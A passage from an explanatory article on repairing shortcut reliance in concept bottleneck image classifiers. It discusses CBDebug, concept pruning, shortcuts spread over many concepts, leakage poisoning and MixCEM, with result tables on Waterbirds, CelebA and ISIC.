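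Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on a post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts and on PIP-Net, a classifier whose concepts are small image patches that recur in the training photographs. Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts for both models. In further tests, GPT-3.5 marked the post-hoc CBM's concepts instead. The datasets included CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair and the shortcut is gender, and the ISIC skin lesion images, where the shortcuts include rulers and ink marks. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, except for ISIC, where it shows AUC multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50.

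| Model and dataset | Feedback | Original | Removal only | Ordinary retraining | Reweighting only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | students | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | students | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | students | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 55.6 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | students | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
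| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | GPT-3.5 | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 61.9 | 58.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 87.5 |
| Post-hoc CBM, CelebA | GPT-3.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, ISIC (AUC) | GPT-3.5 | 39.3 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 52.6 | 58.0 |

Removing concepts without retraining made the post-hoc CBM worse in every test except ISIC, but slightly improved PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the difference comes from the number of concepts each model used, roughly 10 to 30 for the post-hoc CBM and 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. If this is right, sparsity makes a shortcut easier to find but also leaves the classifier with fewer other concepts to use once the shortcut is removed.

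Ordinary retraining did not help much either, since the shortcut still predicted the labels in the training data. On Waterbirds, the original model's main concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake". After these were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, its main concepts included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. With CBDebug, the five main concepts for each class all described birds.

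The improvements are large but unreliable. On Waterbirds with the students' feedback, the post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. The repairs can also lower accuracy for other groups, as on CelebA, where average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On ISIC, the repaired model was only a little better than guessing.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires feedback about concepts. Enouen and Galhotra compared CBDebug with two methods that use no feedback and estimate which images go against a shortcut from how training progresses. The better of them, Learning from Failure, reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. CBDebug's 79.4% on Waterbirds is a clear improvement, but its lead on MetaShift, where it reached 57.3%, is within the normal variation between sessions. They made this comparison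 only for PIP-Net, not for the post-hoc CBM, where CBDebug's gains were largest.

Two students marked which concepts to remove from each trained model, and they often disagreed about named concepts. Their average agreement on the post-hoc CBM was 51% for Waterbirds and 45% for MetaShift, compared with 98% and 82% on PIP-Net's image patches. A word such as "matted" could describe either feathers or grass, while a patch of bamboo is plainly not part of a bird.

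The repaired classifiers did not always use sensible concepts. On CelebA, the main concepts for dark hair after CBDebug were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". Those for blond hair included both "less visible roots" and "more visible roots". The classifier had stopped using "male face" and "female face", but a reader would learn little from the new list about how it recognises hair colour.

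### When the shortcut is not on the list

All these repairs depend on the shortcut having a name that someone can find. The experiments made this likely. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concepts from general lists that contain words such as "dog", and Enouen and Galhotra deliberately added scenery to the Waterbirds list and told the students that some concepts might be misleading. If a list contained only bird features, the reader would have nothing to remove, even if the classifier still depended on the background.

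This can happen when the concept scores themselves depend on the shortcut. Suppose the scores for "webbed feet" and "hooked bill" each depend half on the feature and half on whether there is water. A waterbird on land then scores 0.5 on both, and so does a landbird on water. No classifier that uses only these two concepts can tell the two birds apart. The results Bénard and colleagues got after retraining on bird concepts may be an example.

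Pruning can even remove the means of repair. If "water background" stays on the list with a weight of −1, it cancels the effect of water on the other two scores:

| Image | Webbed feet | Hooked bill | Water background | Feet + bill − water − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Landbird on water | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
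| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Every bird's score now has the correct sign. But a person who saw "water background" in this classifier would probably remove it as a shortcut, and the classifier would again be unable to tell the mismatched birds apart.

A shortcut can also be spread over many concepts. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) examines this problem for gender, using a CBM trained on ImSitu, a dataset of photographs of people's activities. To find concepts that reveal gender, the researchers trained the same kind of model to predict gender and found that its largest weights were on concepts such as "necktie" and "blouse". Checking all 1,976 concepts by hand would have taken too long, so they used a language model to rate the concepts for bias and removed the 46 rated most biased.

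The paper concludes that removing such concepts can make a classifier fairer. But 1,930 concepts remain, and concepts that each predict gender weakly can together predict it well. Suppose 100 unrelated concepts, none of which would look suspicious on a list, each differ between men and women by only 0.2 standard deviations. Guessing gender from one of them would be right 54% of the time, while guessing from their sum would be right 84% of the time.

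For this reason, the researchers also kept only the k largest concept contributions for each image, with k ranging from 5 to 1,000. They report that this can reduce leakage and improve fairness, but the many small contributions also help the model classify accurately. Sparsity may therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut spread across many concepts more than deleting the obvious concepts does, though it lowers accuracy.

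Models with a side channel have the same problem more obviously, because information that bypasses the concepts has no name. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested a hybrid post-hoc CBM, which adds a linear classifier on the full embedding to correct the concept-based scores. In the experiment with known shortcuts, pruning and rescaling improved the hybrid by 6 points and the ordinary post-hoc CBM by 9. They suspect the added classifier still contained information about the shortcut. In the user study, however, the volunteers improved both models by about the same amount.

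### Correcting one image at a time

Pruning changes the classifier for every image, whereas an intervention corrects the concept scores for one image. An intervention helps when, for instance, noise or blur makes the model miss webbed feet that a person can still see. It can't help the original waterbird classifier, because that classifier's concept scores are all correct.

Even when the concept scores are at fault, correcting them may not be enough. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, studied interventions on shifted images and found that they often fail in models with a side channel. Suppose a classifier computes

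webbed feet + hooked bill − 1 + r

where r is a number that a side channel computes from the whole image. On clean photographs, r is about +0.5 for waterbirds and −0.5 for landbirds, which helps when the concepts are incomplete. On a noisy photograph of a waterbird, r might be −1.5, a value that never occurred in training. A person who sets both concepts to 1 then gets a score of −0.5, and the answer is still "landbird". Without r, the score would be +1.

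Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. It also affects concept embedding models, whose lists of numbers still contain information from the image after someone corrects the concept. Ordinary CBMs avoid it because correcting all their concepts gives the final layer the same input whether the image is clean or noisy, so accuracy is the same. But they do worse than concept embedding models on clean images if the concept list is incomplete. With a quarter of CUB's concepts, an ordinary CBM was 56.5% accurate and a concept embedding model 74.4%.

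To combine the advantages of both, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built MixCEM. It represents each concept by a fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for every image. To each of them it adds a vector r(x) computed from the image x, and reduces this addition when the model is unsure about the concept:

concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − H) × r(x)

H is the entropy of the predicted probability p that the concept is present:

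H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If p is 0.99, H is 0.08 and the model uses 92% of r(x). At 0.9 it uses 53%, and at 0.5 it uses only the fixed vectors. The model then blends the "present" and "absent" vectors in proportion to p, and a person's correction sets the blend to one or the other. The model is also trained to classify correctly from only the fixed vectors and the true concept labels, and training sometimes withholds r(x). This prepares the model for images on which r(x) is unreliable.

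On clean images with a quarter of CUB's concepts, MixCEM was 74.5% accurate, the same as the concept embedding model. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no corrections, accuracy fell to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the concept embedding model, so MixCEM's design protects little against noise until a person corrects the concepts. Corrections helped MixCEM much more than the other models. Its largest improvement over the concept embedding model, about 48%, was on noisy pictures of 50 kinds of animals with a tenth of the usual concepts.

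Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested MixCEM on TravelingBirds, the bird dataset with shuffled backgrounds. When the backgrounds no longer matched the species and the concept list was incomplete, MixCEM with every listed concept corrected was over 10 points more accurate than a concept embedding model designed for interventions. With the complete list and no corrections, another model, which also represents concepts by fixed vectors, was more accurate than MixCEM. The researchers suggest that fixed vectors help against shortcuts by blocking information unrelated to the concepts.

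The entropy rule is better suited to noise than to shortcuts. It reduces the influence of the image only when concept predictions are uncertain, and noise tends to make them so. But a model that has learned to associate lawns with landbirds may confidently predict that a duck on a lawn has no webbed feet, in which case the rule would keep most of r(x).

The corrections in these experiments came from the datasets' own labels. A person would make mistakes and would have to correct every new image, whereas pruning a concept takes one decision. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that nobody can correct a concept if the image is too damaged to show whether the concept is present. In that case, MixCEM may not fully block the misleading information.
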